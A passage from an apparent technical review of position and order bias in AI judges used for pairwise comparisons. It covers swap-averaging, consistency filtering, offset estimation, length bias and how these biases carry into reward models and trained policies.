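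To reduce it, they changed how strongly each correct verdict affects the model. Suppose that in a batch of 100 verdicts, 60 favour the first slot and 40 the second. Correct verdicts for the first slot get a weight of 40/50, or 0.8, and correct verdicts for the second get 60/50, or 1.2. If most verdicts in the next batch favour the second slot, correct verdicts for that slot get the lower weight.

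The only ablation of the method compared results with and without the weights. The weights visibly reduced the variation between batches, but the comparison doesn't show whether the model flipped less often. Some of the variation is also chance, since a model that often guesses won't split its verdicts evenly in every batch. This model was right on only 57.5% and 54.8% of pairs in two tests of creative and everyday writing, so it was probably guessing a lot.

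Neither J1's reward nor these weights can easily correct a very strong slot preference. Both projects use GRPO, in which the model writes several verdicts on the same input and learns from the differences in their rewards. If every verdict picks the first slot, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that input. Jia and colleagues removed such cases from training, which discarded over 95% of the inputs towards the end.

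### Raising the content part instead

A reward model can also become more stable by getting better at telling answers apart. Han and colleagues first trained their video model to recognise basic features such as lighting, saturation and centred composition. In an ablation, adding this stage reduced position bias by 6% and raised accuracy by about two points. This stage involved no comparisons between videos, so it probably helped by enlarging the content part, although the researchers didn't measure the two parts separately.

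Better instructions can have a similar effect without any training. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses general models as pairwise reward models for images. GPT-5 agreed with human preferences on 88.7% of pairs in one order and 56.1% in the other, a gap of 32.6 points. Giving it model-written criteria reduced the gap only to 28.2 points. When the model that wrote the criteria saw examples of human preferences with the reasons for them, the gap fell to 9.3 points, with agreement of 93.4% and 84.1%.

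As a rough estimate, if every pair had the same margin and the preferred image always held the same slot in a given run, the margin d would have risen from about 1.2 to 2.2 and the offset b would have fallen from about 0.9 to 0.5. The larger margin alone would have reduced the gap to about 18 points, which is roughly two thirds of the improvement. The examples came from the same benchmark's training data, so the gain may be smaller on other images.

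## Does judging both orders and averaging remove the bias?

Judging both orders and averaging removes a judge's bias towards one slot. But the usual way of averaging makes the judge's preferences look weaker than they are, and it rarely makes verdicts much more accurate. Averaging also doesn't remove biases unrelated to order.

### Three procedures with one name

Developers use "swap-averaging" for three calculations. They can average the probabilities the judge assigns to answer A in the two orders, average the log-odds, or use only the two verdicts and count a disagreement as a tie.

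Suppose A is slightly better (d = 0.5) and the judge strongly favours the first slot (b = 2). It picks A 92% of the time when A comes first and 18% of the time when A comes second. Without order bias, it would pick A 62% of the time.

| Procedure | Result | Implied margin |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | A wins 55% | 0.21 |
| Average the log-odds | (2.5 − 1.5) / 2 = 0.5, so A wins 62% | 0.50 |
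| Count a disagreement as a tie | A wins 17%, B wins 6%, tie 77% | 0.21, with a tie as half a win |

Counting ties as half-wins gives the same margin as averaging probabilities because A's expected score is the average of its two win rates. This holds only if the judge's verdicts vary from call to call. A judge that always gives its more likely verdict would pick A in one order and B in the other. The pair would then tie every time, and repeating the comparison would not reveal the slight preference for A.

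The tie rule is still common advice. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running every comparison twice and, if the verdict flips, declaring a tie or asking a person. With some judges, this turns most comparisons into ties. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), which tests judges of edited images, qwen3.5 reversed its verdict on 60.9% of pairs after a swap, but on only 10.5% after a rerun of the same prompt.

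### How averaging probabilities shrinks the margin

Averaging the two probabilities keeps the better answer ahead but shrinks its margin, just as randomizing the order does, because the average equals the share of labels that an answer wins when the order is random. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) says that averaging removes position bias "by construction", which is true only of the bias's direction.

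Cai and colleagues derive how far the average ends up from one half:

average − ½ = [σ(d) − ½] × (1 − t²) / (1 − u²t²)

Here t is tanh(b/2) and u is tanh(d/2). The value of t equals the first slot's win rate minus the second slot's when the answers are equally good. With b = 2, t is 0.76. In the example, the multiplier is 0.44, so a preference 12 points above one half shrinks to 5 points above. The multiplier is below 1 for any judge with an offset and smallest for answers close in quality.

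Because this shrinkage is uneven, the averages generally don't fit any single set of Bradley-Terry scores, but Cai and colleagues note that the misfit can be small. Over a narrow range of margins, averaging shrinks them all by roughly the same factor, so the fitted ranking stays the same.

*OSCAR* measures the shrinkage in real judges. For close pairs, the theory predicts that a judge keeps a fraction 1 − t² of its sensitivity to quality after averaging, so a judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time would keep 36%. The researchers compared averaging over matched orders with a fit that included order for 15 judges. The median judge kept 93% of its sensitivity, but gemma-3n-E4B kept 71% and Llama-4-Scout kept 54%.

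Someone who only wants to know which of two answers is better can ignore this. It matters when the size of the preference is used, as in the soft labels for AI feedback described earlier. It also matters when a developer combines several judges and gives more weight to the sensitive ones, because order bias can then reduce a judge's influence even after averaging has cancelled the bias's direction.

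### Getting the probabilities

Averaging log-odds recovers d exactly under the model, but it requires a probability from each order, and a judge that answers in text gives only a verdict. Companies generally don't expose the internal probabilities of their strongest models. With an open-weight judge, a developer can read the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first word of the reply. This also takes little compute because the judge doesn't have to write anything.

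Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that this shortcut can increase order bias. On 12% to 49% of pairs from a benchmark of hard technical questions, three Qwen3 judges would not have started with a verdict, even though the prompt asked for a single character. On those pairs, verdicts read from the first word flipped 89.7% of the time when the order was swapped, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote out its answer. Nearly all the flips favoured whichever response came first. The shortcut changed accuracy by less than a percentage point in seven of ten conditions, so a developer who checked only accuracy could miss the added bias. Averaging both orders might cancel much of it, but Villuri and colleagues didn't test that.

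A developer can also ask the judge to write down a probability, but averaging the log-odds is then very sensitive to rounding near certainty. If the judge writes 99% for A when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, averaging the log-odds gives A 87%. If the judge had written 97% instead of 99%, the result would be 79%. The plain average of the probabilities moves only from 64.5% to 63.5%. If the judge writes 100%, the log-odds are infinite.

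Graded verdicts have a similar weakness. Gondara and colleagues scored them from +2 ("A much better") to −2 ("B much better") and warn that splitting these scores into preference and slot bias can go wrong near the ends of the scale. For example, a preference worth 2 and a slot bonus worth 1 should give 3 in one order and −1 in the other. Because the scale stops at 2, the 3 is recorded as 2, and averaging underestimates both, giving 1.5 for the preference and 0.5 for the bonus.

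### Does averaging make verdicts more accurate?

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test, in which 18 judges compared 1,850 pairs in both orders. Most pairs came from RewardBench, and 350 came from JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can recognise correct answers to hard questions. The judges gave probabilities with their verdicts, and the researchers averaged the probabilities. All figures in the table are percentages, and accuracy covers both benchmarks.

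| Judge | Flips, RewardBench | Flips, JudgeBench | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, both averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.7 | 28.3 | 84.3 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.4 | 24.6 | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.4 | 8.7 | 90.7 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1 | 12.9 | 93.0 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3 | 3.1 | 93.0 | 93.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.3 | 0.9 | 92.6 | 92.9 |

No judge gained as much as a point overall. Li and colleagues call averaging "a robustness step rather than a source of accuracy".

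Averaging the two orders can raise accuracy by at most half the flip rate. When a verdict flips, it is right in exactly one of the two orders, so a judge that sees a random order already gets half of those pairs right. GPT-4.1 mini flipped on 12% of all pairs, so averaging could have added up to about 6 points of accuracy, but it added only 0.6. Its averaged probabilities must have picked the right answer on only about 55% of the flipped pairs. Order had decided those verdicts mostly because the judge could barely tell which answer was correct.

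Gemini 3 Flash was the exception. It picked the second slot in both orders on 77 JudgeBench pairs and the first slot on 9, often with high confidence. Averaging raised its accuracy by 6.1 points on the 270 held-out JudgeBench pairs, the only gain that remained statistically significant after correction for testing 18 judges.

Averaging helped more with the judges' confidence. The researchers measured how well low confidence identified wrong verdicts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaging raised this score from 0.77 to 0.86 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 0.63 to 0.78 for GPT-4.1 mini, but made almost no difference for GPT-6 Astra. The pull towards one half distorts the judge's own margin, but it can help users recognise when to distrust the judge.

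### Estimating the offset instead

If a judge's offset is about the same on every pair, a developer can estimate it from part of the data and correct the rest, without judging every pair in both orders.

The data allow this only if the comparisons connect all the items and include a loop like the one described earlier, in which the order effects don't cancel. In one common design, a developer compares every new model only with the same baseline and always shows the baseline second. These comparisons contain no loops, so the data can't separate a bonus for the first slot from a weak baseline. The new models still rank correctly among themselves because each gets the same bonus, but the bonus distorts all their win rates against the baseline.

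Showing a small share of the pairs in both orders can be enough to solve the problem. Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs and shows 500 of them in both orders. If the judge picks the first slot both times on 150 of those pairs and the second slot both times on 50, the earlier formula gives b = 0.55, with a margin of error of about 0.16. This takes 10,500 calls, compared with 20,000 for showing every pair in both orders.

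DIAL, Cai and colleagues' method, estimates each judge's offset together with quality scores for the chatbots being compared, then adjusts the scores using a limited number of human votes. To test uneven orders, the researchers took the five of their 21 judges that flipped most and kept every verdict from one order but only 5% from the other. A fit that pooled the judges and ignored order became much worse at predicting human votes, while DIAL's predictions stayed stable on all three datasets. They remained stable after the researchers added eight artificial judges that picked the first slot 90% of the time regardless of the answers. Because DIAL also used 60 to 300 human votes, this test doesn't show how accurate the estimated offsets were.

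In a simulation with known offsets, DIAL's typical error in b after 20,000 verdicts was about 0.04, compared with 0.68 for methods that assumed no offset.

Swapping every pair cancels each pair's offset even if the offsets differ, whereas an estimate of b from 500 pairs has to apply to the other 9,500. When Cai and colleagues let the offset vary widely in the simulation, the correlation between DIAL's ranking and the true one fell from 0.97 to 0.93. Real offsets can change direction with the task or the prompt layout, so the pairs swapped to estimate b should come from the same task and use the same prompt as the rest.

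Correcting for order also doesn't bring a judge much closer to human opinion. In *OSCAR*, a position term reduced the error in predicting unseen AI verdicts by 14% to 23% on four datasets. It reduced the error in predicting human votes by only 1.5% on the one dataset where this was tested.

### More than two positions

Two answers have only two possible orders, but judges often choose from longer lists. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) studied six open-weight judges that read one story, news summary or chatbot answer at a time and picked one of five listed scores, each with a description. They tried three ways of using ten calls per answer: ten orderings that put every score in every position equally often, ten random orderings, and the same ordering ten times.

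If position had no effect, the judges would pick the item in each position 20% of the time across the balanced orderings. On the news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the item listed last 31% of the time and the item listed first 12% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the item listed first, and GPT-OSS-120B was close to neutral.

Balanced and random orderings agreed with human scores about equally well, with no detectable difference in 10 of 12 comparisons. Three balanced orderings gave 70% of the gain from ten, and five gave 87%. Repeating one ordering ten times gave only 8%, so almost all of the benefit came from varying the order rather than from making more calls.

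Balanced orderings matched human judgments better than the fixed one in 8 of 12 comparisons. The largest gains went to judges with a clear bias, but Gemma-3-12B, also quite biased, showed no detectable gain on stories, and the nearly neutral GPT-OSS-120B gained slightly on summaries. Xu and colleagues' conclusion that balancing helps only strongly biased judges therefore slightly oversimplifies the results.

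The top-ranked answer was much less stable than these correlations suggest. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each request, once with balanced orderings and once with the fixed one. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, the top answer changed on 21% to 38% of requests, depending on the dataset. A judge can have almost no average bias and still score individual answers differently when the order changes. Some of these changes in the top answer may only be broken ties, because a fixed ordering gives mostly whole-number scores and averaging ten orderings gives finer ones.

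When a judge scored several criteria in one prompt, changing the order of the criteria also moved the average score on one criterion by up to 0.8 points out of 5. Randomising the list of scores doesn't correct this. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the scores had almost no effect on the bias, while adding worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced it by about a third.

Shuffling can also fail when a judge rates many items in one prompt. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) models such batches by letting each rating affect the next. Averaging each item's ratings can then distort the comparison, and collecting more ratings only makes the wrong result look more certain.

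### What the second call costs

Judging both orders doubles the number of calls. In the test by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra cost about $12 per 1,000 judgments, so judging a million pairs in a second order would add about $12,000. On their pairs, adding the second order raised accuracy by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. With a judge this consistent, it makes more sense to judge a sample of pairs in both orders first and see whether the verdicts flip often enough to justify doing the same for the rest.

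Judging both orders adds little cost when the judge is cheap, and the averaged confidence can show which pairs need a better judge. JEV is a commercial judge that returns a verdict and probabilities without writing any text, for about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments. Li and colleagues had it judge 1,610 pairs in both orders and sent the 31% with averaged confidence below 90% to GPT-6 Astra. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone and cost 41% as much. On two new sets of harder questions, 74% of pairs went to GPT-6 Astra, and the saving fell to a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's cost.

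### Biases that comparisons alone can't reveal

Averaging over orders removes neither a preference for long answers nor framing effects. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* proves that if every answer has its own quality score, a developer cannot add a length term to the model and estimate it the way they estimate b.

Suppose a judge prefers a long answer to a short one by 1 in log-odds, after averaging over orders. The long answer could be better by 1 with no length bias, equally good with a length bias of 1, or worse by 1 with a length bias of 2. All three explanations predict the same verdicts. Adding more answers doesn't help, because any change in the length bias can be offset by changing the quality scores of all the long answers. In 48 sets of real verdicts, changing the assumed bias and refitting the scores left the fit identical to four decimal places. Having 26 times as many comparisons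 made no difference.

Software that estimates length bias has to make an assumption, usually that length and quality are unrelated. In one test, the researchers made this true by adding empty elaboration to answers at random. Correcting for length then found 85% of the best answers, while a majority vote over both orders found 61%, the same as no correction. On real news summaries, where people tended to prefer longer ones, correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%.

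A judge's preference for models from its own family can be just as hard to isolate. *OSCAR* gives an example in which one judge from each of two model families compares models from both families. If both judges are undecided, the models may be equally good. Alternatively, one model may be better, but its own family's judge is biased against it and the other judge is biased towards its own family. A judge from a third family can help distinguish these explanations because none of the candidates belong to its family.

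For length, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* proposes writing the same content in a short and a long version and giving both the same quality score. Comparing them then measures the length bias directly, much as swapping the answers measures b. Researchers still have to decide that the extra words add nothing, which is easy for empty phrases but much harder for an explanation that some readers would want.

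Their other proposal is to check a correction against a few trusted labels and use it only if the corrected scores agree with the labels at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With ten or more labels, no correction for length passed this check where length was a legitimate sign of quality. Where length was misleading, only 34% of corrections passed with ten labels, and 59% passed with forty.

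## What is gained and lost by discarding verdicts that flip?

Consistency filtering keeps a pair only if the judge picks the same answer in both orders. This removes position bias from the labels, but it also discards many close comparisons and makes the remaining preferences look stronger than they are. Biases unrelated to order stay in the data, and filtering can amplify them.

### What survives the filter

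Suppose the judge's verdicts in the two orders are independent draws from the Bradley-Terry model with an order offset. Answer A survives as the winner if it wins from both slots, which has probability σ(d + b) × σ(d − b). Answer B survives as the winner with probability σ(−d − b) × σ(−d + b). The ratio of these probabilities is e^(d + b) × e^(d − b), or e^(2d). The offset cancels, which leaves

share of surviving labels for A = σ(2d)

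The table compares this with the labels of a judge that has no order bias, and gives the share of pairs kept. Its figures, like the formula, are calculated from the model rather than measured.

| True margin d | Better answer's share, unbiased judge | Better answer's share, after filtering | Pairs kept, b = 0 | Pairs kept, b = 1 | Pairs kept, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 39% | 21% |
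| 0.5 | 62% | 73% | 53% | 42% | 23% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 61% | 50% | 29% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% | 79% | 71% | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.8% | 91% | 87% | 73% |

Discarding verdicts that flip doubles the margin, because two matching verdicts are stronger evidence than one but the dataset records them as a single win. Averaging the probabilities understates the margin instead. With b = 1, filtering raises a margin of 0.5 to 1, while averaging shrinks it to 0.40.

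Doubling is easier to handle than the shrinkage from averaging. Every pair's margin doubles, so the margins still add up and the ranking stays the same. A developer can undo the doubling by halving the reward model's scores, without knowing b, whereas undoing the shrinkage requires an estimate of b.

The filter also raises the share of easy comparisons. If a pool has equal numbers of pairs at each of the five margins in the table, pairs with a margin of 2 or 3 make up 40% of it, but 55% of the pairs that survive when b is 1. They would make up 51% of the survivors if b were zero, so most of the increase comes from requiring two matching verdicts, not from order bias.

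If b is the bias toward the first slot and d is the quality margin between the answers, the first slot wins in both orders with probability σ(b + d) × σ(b − d). This stays the same if d changes sign, so a flip is evidence that the answers are close, but not of which is better. Discarding flipped pairs therefore mostly removes information about the size of margins from the reward model's training data. When b is 1 and known, filtering loses none of the Fisher information about d for equal answers, about 40% at d = 1 and about 80% at d = 2. When one answer is fairly clearly better, occasional flips are the main sign that the margin is 2 rather than 4.

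A deterministic judge always gives the likelier verdict, so it picks the same answer twice only if the margin is larger than the offset. With b = 1, filtering discards every pair with a margin below 1 and keeps every pair above it. The better answer wins every remaining pair, so the labels can't distinguish a margin of 1.1 from one of 5. GPT-4o-mini is close to deterministic, since its verdicts hardly ever changed between identical calls. The exact doubling no longer holds for such a judge because its second verdict is not an independent draw.

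The doubling is sometimes harmless. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had Qwen3-32B compare options on one quality at a time, such as how much privacy an action preserves. They judged every pair in both orders, kept only the consistent verdicts and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to them. They used the scores to find a direction in another model's internal space and rescaled that direction to a standard length, which removes any overall doubling.

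Their design also limits the damage from losing close pairs. Each option appeared in about 30 comparisons, so two options whose direct comparison was discarded could still be ranked through their results against others. In a preference dataset with only two answers per request, once a pair is discarded, the reward model can learn about those answers only from similar ones elsewhere in the data.

### Which pairs go missing in practice

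Flips concentrate on close pairs when closeness is defined by people's ratings. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six AI judges compare school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they are to understand. The table gives position consistency for three of the judges, with pairs grouped by the gap in the teachers' ranking.

| Judge | All pairs | Closest quarter | Farthest quarter | Correlation with teachers' ranking |
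|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |

A filter that discards verdicts that flip would keep Gemma-3-4B's verdicts on the farthest pairs five times as often as those on the closest ones. It would also discard more than half of the farthest pairs, where the teachers found a large difference.

Gemma-3-4B's verdicts flipped far more often than GPT-5.4-nano's, but it ranked the texts about as well. Brocai and Becker argue that errors on close pairs hardly matter for a ranking, because swapping two neighbours changes little. Across their judges and two collections of texts, ranking accuracy correlated strongly with consistency on the farthest pairs (0.90) but only weakly with consistency on the closest pairs (0.25). These correlations are based on only 12 data points.

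This argument is reassuring for ranking a varied set of texts, but less so for reward modeling. A reward model is often used to choose between several answers from the same policy. Those answers can be close in quality, and the filter removes the examples that resemble them most.

Pairs can also flip because the judge can't tell which answer is better. An expert may see a huge difference between a correct proof and a wrong one while the judge's margin d is near zero. *J4R* (2025) reports that consistency falls as tasks get harder and is very poor on reasoning tasks. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate rose from 13% on general chat questions to 38% on JudgeBench's harder ones, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 8% to 25%. With a weaker judge, the filter would remove the examples that could have taught the reward model something the judge doesn't know. This loss depends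 on the judge, since Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on the harder questions than on the general ones.

The verdicts that survive are mostly consistent with each other. Zarei and colleagues examined 800 sets of three summaries of the same article. A judge had a stable winner for all three pairs in only 117 to 365 of the sets, depending on the judge and layout. Among those, at most 1.7% contained a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Coin tosses would produce cycles in 25% of sets. The surviving preferences are therefore far from random, although always preferring the longer summary would also avoid cycles.

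### Filtering single criteria

Discarding a whole pair is wasteful if the judge is unsure about only one aspect of it. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) applies the filter to individual criteria instead. Its judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, compares two computer programs on a list of criteria written for the task, such as correctness or the look of the output, then repeats each comparison with the programs swapped. Criteria with the same verdict in both orders go to a final judging step, which picks the overall winner or calls a tie.

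Before filtering, 44.4% of the criterion verdicts favoured the first program and 31.5% the second, a gap of 12.9 points. After filtering, the shares were 40.3% and 42.0%. Filtering removed at least one criterion from 92.9% of the examples, so a rule that discarded every example with an unstable criterion would have kept only 7.1% of them.

The paper's counts are inconsistent. It reports that the filter removed 25,464 verdicts, about 34% of the total, but also that the number of verdicts fell from 75,177 to 55,511, a drop of 19,666, or 26%. Either percentage could be correct.

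If the totals before and after filtering are right, the filter removed about a third of the verdicts favouring the first program, nearly half of the ties and under 2% of the verdicts favouring the second program. A strong bias towards the first slot would produce a pattern like this, because a program that wins from the second slot does so despite the bias and will usually win from the first slot too.

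The vanishing tilt toward one position is weak evidence that discarding verdicts that flip helps. A verdict that holds in both orders cannot depend on position, so the tilt had to shrink whether or not the remaining verdicts were good. Accuracy at predicting human preferences is a better test, and this filter raised it by one percentage point, from 63.6% to 64.6%. That is about 38 more correct predictions out of 3,785, some of which could be due to chance.

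Filtering verdicts criterion by criterion can also change which qualities the final verdict reflects. When Zarei and colleagues had judges assess summaries on four criteria, with written analysis and a tie option, the median inconsistency rate was 43% for informativeness and 4% for fluency. A filter would remove many verdicts on which summary covers the important facts and keep nearly all verdicts on grammar and style, most of which were ties.

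### When is a tie the right answer?

A developer can record a tie instead of discarding a pair whose verdict flips. The tie is correct if people can't choose between the answers either, but it loses information if they agree that one is better.

In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) measured this for ties with another cause. To stop judges from rewarding answers merely for displaying citations, they wrote five prompts with increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations. They tested the prompts on two sets of 100 pairs in which both answers reached the same correct conclusion. In one set, the answer without citations was slightly more specific, and human annotators mostly called a tie. In the other, the answer with citations omitted a necessary step, and both annotators preferred the answer without citations in 91 of 100 pairs.

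On pairs that people found hard to separate, the second and third strictest prompts produced ties 96% to 100% of the time, close to the human rate of 96%. But on pairs with a missing step, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the better answer only 71.5% of the time with the second strictest prompt, and DeepSeek V4-Flash only 79.0%. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties.

These extra ties rarely matched human indecision. Claude called a tie on 42 of the 100 pairs and DeepSeek on 33, but people had also been undecided on only about five of each model's ties. Placing the ties at random would have produced three or four matches.

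The strictest prompt told judges to call a tie whenever both conclusions were correct. GPT-5.5 followed that instruction and picked the better answer 2% of the time. The judges were still at least 93% accurate when one answer was plainly wrong, so a developer who tested only obvious cases would have missed the problem.

Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost distinctions with a two-step procedure. The model first rewrote both answers as standard records without citations, listing any missing support, and then compared the records. It picked the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of cases. However, listing the missing support is already part of the judging, and the procedure used about four times as much text as a single verdict.

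Ties from a swap test may fall on close pairs more reliably than ties prompted by an instruction, because they come from inconsistency in the judge's verdicts. In the school-text experiment, GPT-5.4-mini's flips would have become ties on 34% of the closest pairs and only 4% of the farthest, so the rule would have recorded genuine closeness. Gemma-3-4B's flips would have become ties on 54% of the farthest pairs, which would have hidden large differences.

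### Consistency is not correctness

A judge that always picks the longer answer gives the same verdict in either order, so discarding verdicts that flip removes none of its labels, even those where the longer answer is worse.

Filtering can strengthen such a preference. If length adds f to the longer answer's log-odds, the surviving labels follow σ(2(d + f)), so the filter doubles the length bias along with the quality margin d. In the earlier example of a prompt that praised thoroughness, the slightly worse long answer won 82% of the time when the log-odds were averaged, and it wins 95% of the time with filtering.

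Filtering also adds to the problem by keeping some kinds of pairs more often than others. Suppose the longer answer is better by 1 in half the pairs and worse by 1 in the other half, and the judge has a length bias of 1 and an order offset of 1. When the longer answer is better, the quality difference and length bias add up to a margin of 2, and 71% of pairs survive. When it is worse, they cancel, and only 39% survive. With random order and no filtering, the longer answer wins 67% of the labels. Filtering raises this to 81%, even though the longer answer is better in only half the original pairs.

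How much this matters depends on the judge and the task. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and verdict on chat questions, with correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Zarei and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.25 on summaries before they controlled length. Both studies used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b as judges, so the same judge's verdicts can appear nearly unrelated to length on one task and correlated with it on another.

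A judge can also miss an error when its criteria leave out the point that matters. The worked example in *CriterAlign* asks for a program that draws Rule 30, a pattern in which each cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. As printed, one of the two programs gets three of the eight possible cases wrong and would draw a single diagonal line. A plain judge preferred it for its simplicity. The paper's method chose the correct program, but the five criteria the paper lists in support concern matters such as colour, adjustable settings and the edges of the grid, and none mentions that the rejected program follows the wrong rule. One criterion favours the winner for letting the user change the settings while it runs, which neither program does.

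Measuring correctness requires known answers. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) reports both consistency and consistent accuracy, which is the share of pairs on which the judge is right in both orders. Dividing consistent accuracy by consistency gives the accuracy of the labels a filter would keep. For Kirin's evaluator, filtering would have given 79% accuracy instead of the content part's 65%, but it would have discarded three quarters of the data.

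Requiring several judges to agree has a similar weakness, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the share of contaminated labels left after filtering differed by 4.4 points between majority vote and an alternative method.

### Four ways to treat a flipped pair

A developer can drop a flipped pair, call it a tie, give it a soft label, or send it to a person. The table shows the margin a reward model would learn under each policy when b = 1, assuming the person has no order bias and sees the same quality margin as the judge.

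| Treatment | Learned margin, true margin 0.5 | Learned margin, true margin 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop it | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Tie, counted as half a win each | 0.40 | 2.6 |
| Soft label from averaged log-odds | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| Person decides | 0.70 | 4.8 |

Discarding flipped verdicts makes most sense when answers are plentiful and each appears in many comparisons, or when only the ranking matters. Some evidence also suggests that removing doubtful labels helps training. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found better results on almost all benchmarks after discarding pairs whose label conflicted with an independent reward model. However, that filter could catch errors that a judge makes consistently, which discarding flipped verdicts would miss.

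Recording a flipped verdict as a tie keeps the pair and trains the reward model to score the two answers similarly. This suits pairs that people would also find hard to separate, but it does harm when the judge flipped because the content was too difficult for it. Some systems need a winner every time, and *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) describes one that picks at random when the two verdicts disagree. For a single comparison, the second call doesn't improve the result, because each answer has exactly the same chance of winning as if the judge were called once with the answers in random order.

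Soft labels preserve the most information, but only if the judge can supply trustworthy probabilities. Two verdicts that flip don't show which answer is better, but probabilities of 90% and 30% for the same answer average to 60%, which suggests a slight preference for it.

People can help most on pairs where they know something the judge doesn't. If a human label costs ten times as much as an AI verdict, judging 1,000 pairs in both orders costs as much as 200 human labels. If 30% of the pairs flip, sending those to people brings the total to 500 human labels, half the cost of having people label every pair. But people also disagree on pairs that really are close in quality, so paying for labels there adds little.

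*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) favours estimating each annotator's reliability over removing the labels they were least confident about. In Cai and colleagues' method, human votes adjust the quality scores, so they also affect pairs that never flipped. A developer who sends only flipped pairs to people would never discover the judge's consistent preference for length, so some of the human budget should go to a random sample of pairs that did not flip.

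Developers can reverse the decision to discard flipped verdicts if the pipeline stores both verdicts for each pair and the order that produced each one. They can then train one reward model with the flipped pairs removed, one with them marked as ties and one with the two verdicts averaged, and compare how well the models match human judgments. If the dataset keeps only the pairs whose verdicts did not flip, developers cannot make this comparison or tell how many pairs were removed.

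## What do trained policies inherit from these biases?

A policy isn't given the judge's prompt during training. It learns from stored labels, a reward model's scores, or the verdicts of a judge that runs during training, so an order or framing bias can reach it only by changing those signals. If answers were shown in random order, order bias shrinks the reward differences between them. If one source's answers usually appeared in the slot the judge favours, the reward favours that source's style. Order bias can also make a pairwise judge used during training less sensitive to quality. A framing bias can reward the policy for whatever the wording of the judge's prompt favours.

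There seems to be no published experiment that changes only how a pipeline handles order and then measures the trained policy. The predictions about order below therefore rest mostly on arithmetic, with some related experiments to check them against. There is much better evidence that policies pick up biases towards features of the answers themselves.

### Smaller reward differences

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, restate the known formula for the best policy under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model:

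new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(reward / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty (papers usually call it β). Training therefore shifts the log-odds between two answers by their reward margin divided by λ.

Suppose λ is 0.25, answer A is better than B by 0.5, and the policy starts out equally likely to write either. If an unbiased judge provides the labels, the policy learns to write A 88% of the time. If the judge has an order offset of 1 and the answers are shown in random order, the reward model learns a margin of 0.40, and the policy writes A 83% of the time. With an offset of 2, the margin falls to 0.21 and the policy writes A 70% of the time, so it still shifts toward the better answer, but less than it would with an unbiased judge.

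Close pairs lose a larger share of their margin, so a developer can't fully cancel the bias by lowering λ. That would work only if all margins shrank by the same proportion, because the bias would then act exactly like a stronger penalty. A developer who tunes λ by looking at the results might lower it without knowing about the bias, but the policy would still learn too little from small differences in quality, relative to large ones. It could also learn the wrong preference in the unusual cases where uneven comparisons reverse a ranking.

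GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers. It divides those differences by the group's spread, which hides some of the shrinkage. For example, halving every reward in a group has no effect after that division. But the reward model's random errors don't shrink along with the margins, so they make up more of the remaining differences, and the division magnifies them too.

DPO has no separate reward model, but the same shrinkage applies. Pan and colleagues derive the policy that DPO reaches if winning and losing answers are independent draws. Under that assumption, DPO multiplies each answer's starting probability by a power of how often the answer wins divided by how often it loses. If a judge always picks the first slot and the order is random, every answer wins as often as it loses, so the ratio is 1 and the policy stays where it started.

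### A style that kept getting the better slot

The outcome changes when the order of answers depends on their source. Suppose a policy can write in two styles and initially uses each for half of its answers. Answers in one style are worse by 0.5, the judge gives the first slot an advantage of 1, and λ is again 0.25.

| How the pipeline ordered the answers | Learned margin of the worse style | Policy's answers in that style after training |
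|---|---|---|
| Any order, unbiased judge | −0.50 | 12% |
| Random order | −0.40 | 17% |
| Worse style first in 75% of pairs | 0.05 | 55% |
| Worse style always first | 0.50 | 88% |

In this example, the policy loses five percentage points under random order, while a fixed order makes it adopt the style it should have nearly abandoned. The penalty's strength, λ, matters a great deal because an undeserved bonus of 1 multiplies a style's odds by e^(1/λ), or about 55 here.

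The prediction assumes that the reward model can recognise the style, that the policy can already produce it, and that training reaches the best policy under the penalty. Real training runs stop earlier, so the percentages are better read as a ranking of the four cases than as forecasts.

### A judge that runs during training

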